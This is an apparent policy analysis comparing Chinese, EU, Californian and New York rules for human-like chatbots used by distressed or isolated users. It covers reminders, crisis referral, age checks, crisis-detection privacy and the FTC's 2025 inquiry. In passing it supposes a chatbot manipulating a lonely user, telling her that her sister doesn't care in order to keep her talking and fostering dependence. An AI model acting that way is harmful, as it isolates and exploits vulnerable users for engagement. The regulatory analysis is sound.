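China's rules come closest to addressing her situation, if regulators decide that a general-purpose chatbot offers continuing emotional interaction. The exemption for assistants would not cover a chatbot that comforts the same person every night. She would get a reminder at 1 a.m., and the company would have to warn her again if she showed signs of excessive dependence. It would also have to avoid encouraging dependence that damaged her relationship with her sister.

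Article 5 of the EU AI Act applies to a chatbot only if it manipulates a user in a way that could cause significant harm. A chatbot might break the law if it told a user that her sister didn't care about her in order to keep her talking. It would not break the law by only listening to her every night, even if she gradually lost touch with everyone else.

Suppose she then writes that she no longer wants to live. California and New York require a referral to a crisis service if their laws apply. China requires the company to contact the person she named at registration if the danger is clear, but if she named her husband, the company may get no answer. Article 5 does not require any response.

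Most legal protections for distressed users of human-like chatbots depend on a lasting characteristic, such as age, or on an open sign of suicidal thinking. Outside China, the law largely does not cover the weeks when a user is withdrawing from other people but has not shown such a sign. Improving the messages that refer users to help would not close this gap.

### Do reminders help?

California, New York and China all use notices telling users that a chatbot is not human. There is little direct evidence on whether these notices reduce attachment or harm, but related studies suggest the effect would be small.

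Few people who turn to chatbots for support seem to think they are talking to a person, so a notice that the chatbot is an AI would correct a mistaken belief for only a few of them. Volpato's participants mostly understood that a chatbot is not a person, but many still used one habitually or felt close to it. The volunteers in Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial had signed up to talk to an AI, and warm versions still made them sadder to leave. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, labelling advice as coming from an AI reduced people's trust in it but not its influence.

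These findings suggest that a company could meet New York's disclosure rule without making its chatbot much less influential. Changing how the chatbot talks, as Adam's Law requires for children, is likely to matter more. The adolescents in Kim and colleagues' experiment felt less close to a chatbot that presented itself openly as a machine, but they only read short conversations and didn't use the chatbot over time.

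Reminders could also hurt isolated people. Someone who has just confided something they could tell nobody else may take the reminder to mean that nobody is there, and may stop talking without having anyone else to turn to. New York's law makes no exception for a user who is describing suicidal thoughts when the three-hour reminder is due. However, some respondents in Ajmani and colleagues' survey chose a chatbot because it was not a person they could burden, and the same reminder could reassure them.

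Wording and timing may determine which reaction is more common. "You are talking to an AI" leaves the user alone with that fact, while a suggestion to confide in a particular friend gives them something to do. Break reminders address how long people use the chatbot rather than what they believe about it. But a reminder is a much weaker intervention than the two-week break from AI in Zhao and colleagues' trial, and people can dismiss it immediately.

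California would be a good place to test reminders, because companies there don't have to show them to adults who know they are using AI. A company could randomly assign adult users to see no reminder, a plain notice or a notice that also suggests contacting someone. A month later, it could ask them about loneliness, attachment and contact with other people. Comparing screen time alone would not show whether the reminders helped, since people might leave the chatbot and lie awake.

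New York's law also makes a rougher comparison possible. Suppose average nightly use fell from 40 minutes to 34 in New York after the law took effect, and from 40 to 38 in a similar state without such a law. The estimated effect would be:

(34 − 40) − (38 − 40) = −4 minutes

This comparison would be valid only if the two states had been on similar trends beforehand. Even then, the suicide protocol started on the same day and could explain part of the difference. Only the companies have the usage records needed to make the comparison.

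### The Federal Trade Commission

The United States has no federal law equivalent to these four, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) mentions that the FTC and Congress were investigating companies' chatbot policies in 2025.

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies that offer chatbots, including OpenAI, Meta and the company behind Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. It also asked how they make money from users' engagement and what they tell users and parents about the risks. It issued the orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for a study without accusing a company of breaking the law.

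The FTC's inquiry focuses on children and teenagers, so it may reveal less about adults in distress. Its greatest value for users in distress may be access to evidence, because the FTC can compel a company to hand over internal records of harm that researchers have had to request.

### Objections and replies

Industry groups objected mainly to the burden of the bill that became Adam's Law. In its July 2026 analysis, *SB 1119* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records that a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the rules too prescriptive, TechNet said they overlapped with SB 243, and American Innovators Network said they would cost startups too much.

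The final law partly meets these objections. It removes the overlapping duties, requires audits every two years instead of every year, and exempts companies with revenue below $500 million from audits until 2032. OpenAI supported it. Smaller companies must still follow the other rules, which matters because they may run companion chatbots with weaker protections.

The final law also dropped qualified researchers' access to anonymised audit data, which was in the version analysed in July. The people best placed to find out whether the law works will therefore have less evidence.

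In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064, an earlier bill that would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot unless it was not foreseeably capable of certain harmful conduct (DLA Piper, 2025). Newsom feared that this could amount to a ban. His concern was reasonable, because hardly any company could guarantee that a language model would never produce such conduct. Adam's Law instead requires companies to take reasonable measures to prevent it, a standard they can meet even if the chatbot occasionally fails.

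The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made a similar argument about a social media law that Newsom signed on the same day. It said that law would cut young people off from essential information and experiences. The social media law is not about chatbots, but the argument also applies to a teenager whose only confidant is a chatbot. A one-hour limit could end the conversation at the worst moment, although the law separately requires companies to offer crisis support.

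**Privacy.** Eichen and Leong explain that apps will mostly receive the user's age bracket from the phone's operating system, and this reveals little about the user. In a web browser, companies may have to use face scans or identity documents, because asking people their age is not enough under the state's proposed standard. Adults must also go through these checks unless the company gives everyone the protections for children. People who are too ashamed to tell a friend about their despair may not want to show a chatbot company their identity documents.

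Crisis detection raises a harder privacy problem, because a company can't find suicidal users without analysing what everyone writes. With a monitor as accurate as Sona's, roughly four out of five alerts on a general-purpose chatbot could be false. If the company called an emergency contact after every alert, as China's rules could be read to require, it would tell many families about a suicidal crisis that didn't exist. The Chinese text does require clear signs of danger, but a call could still expose someone who is hiding their distress from an abusive relative. Adam's Law handles this better, since it doesn't require a company to notify a parent in an imminent crisis if doing so risks serious harm to the child.

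A company that fears lawsuits might stop its chatbot from discussing distress at all. Adam's Law bans encouraging a child to rely on a chatbot for emotional support, but it doesn't ban offering support, and it expressly allows information about abuse and bullying. A cautious company may not make that distinction. China's rules give companies less room to simply refuse, because they require chatbots to calm users in distress and encourage them to seek help. California and New York could add a similar duty and ask companies to report how often their chatbots end or refuse a conversation with someone at risk, as well as the number of referrals.
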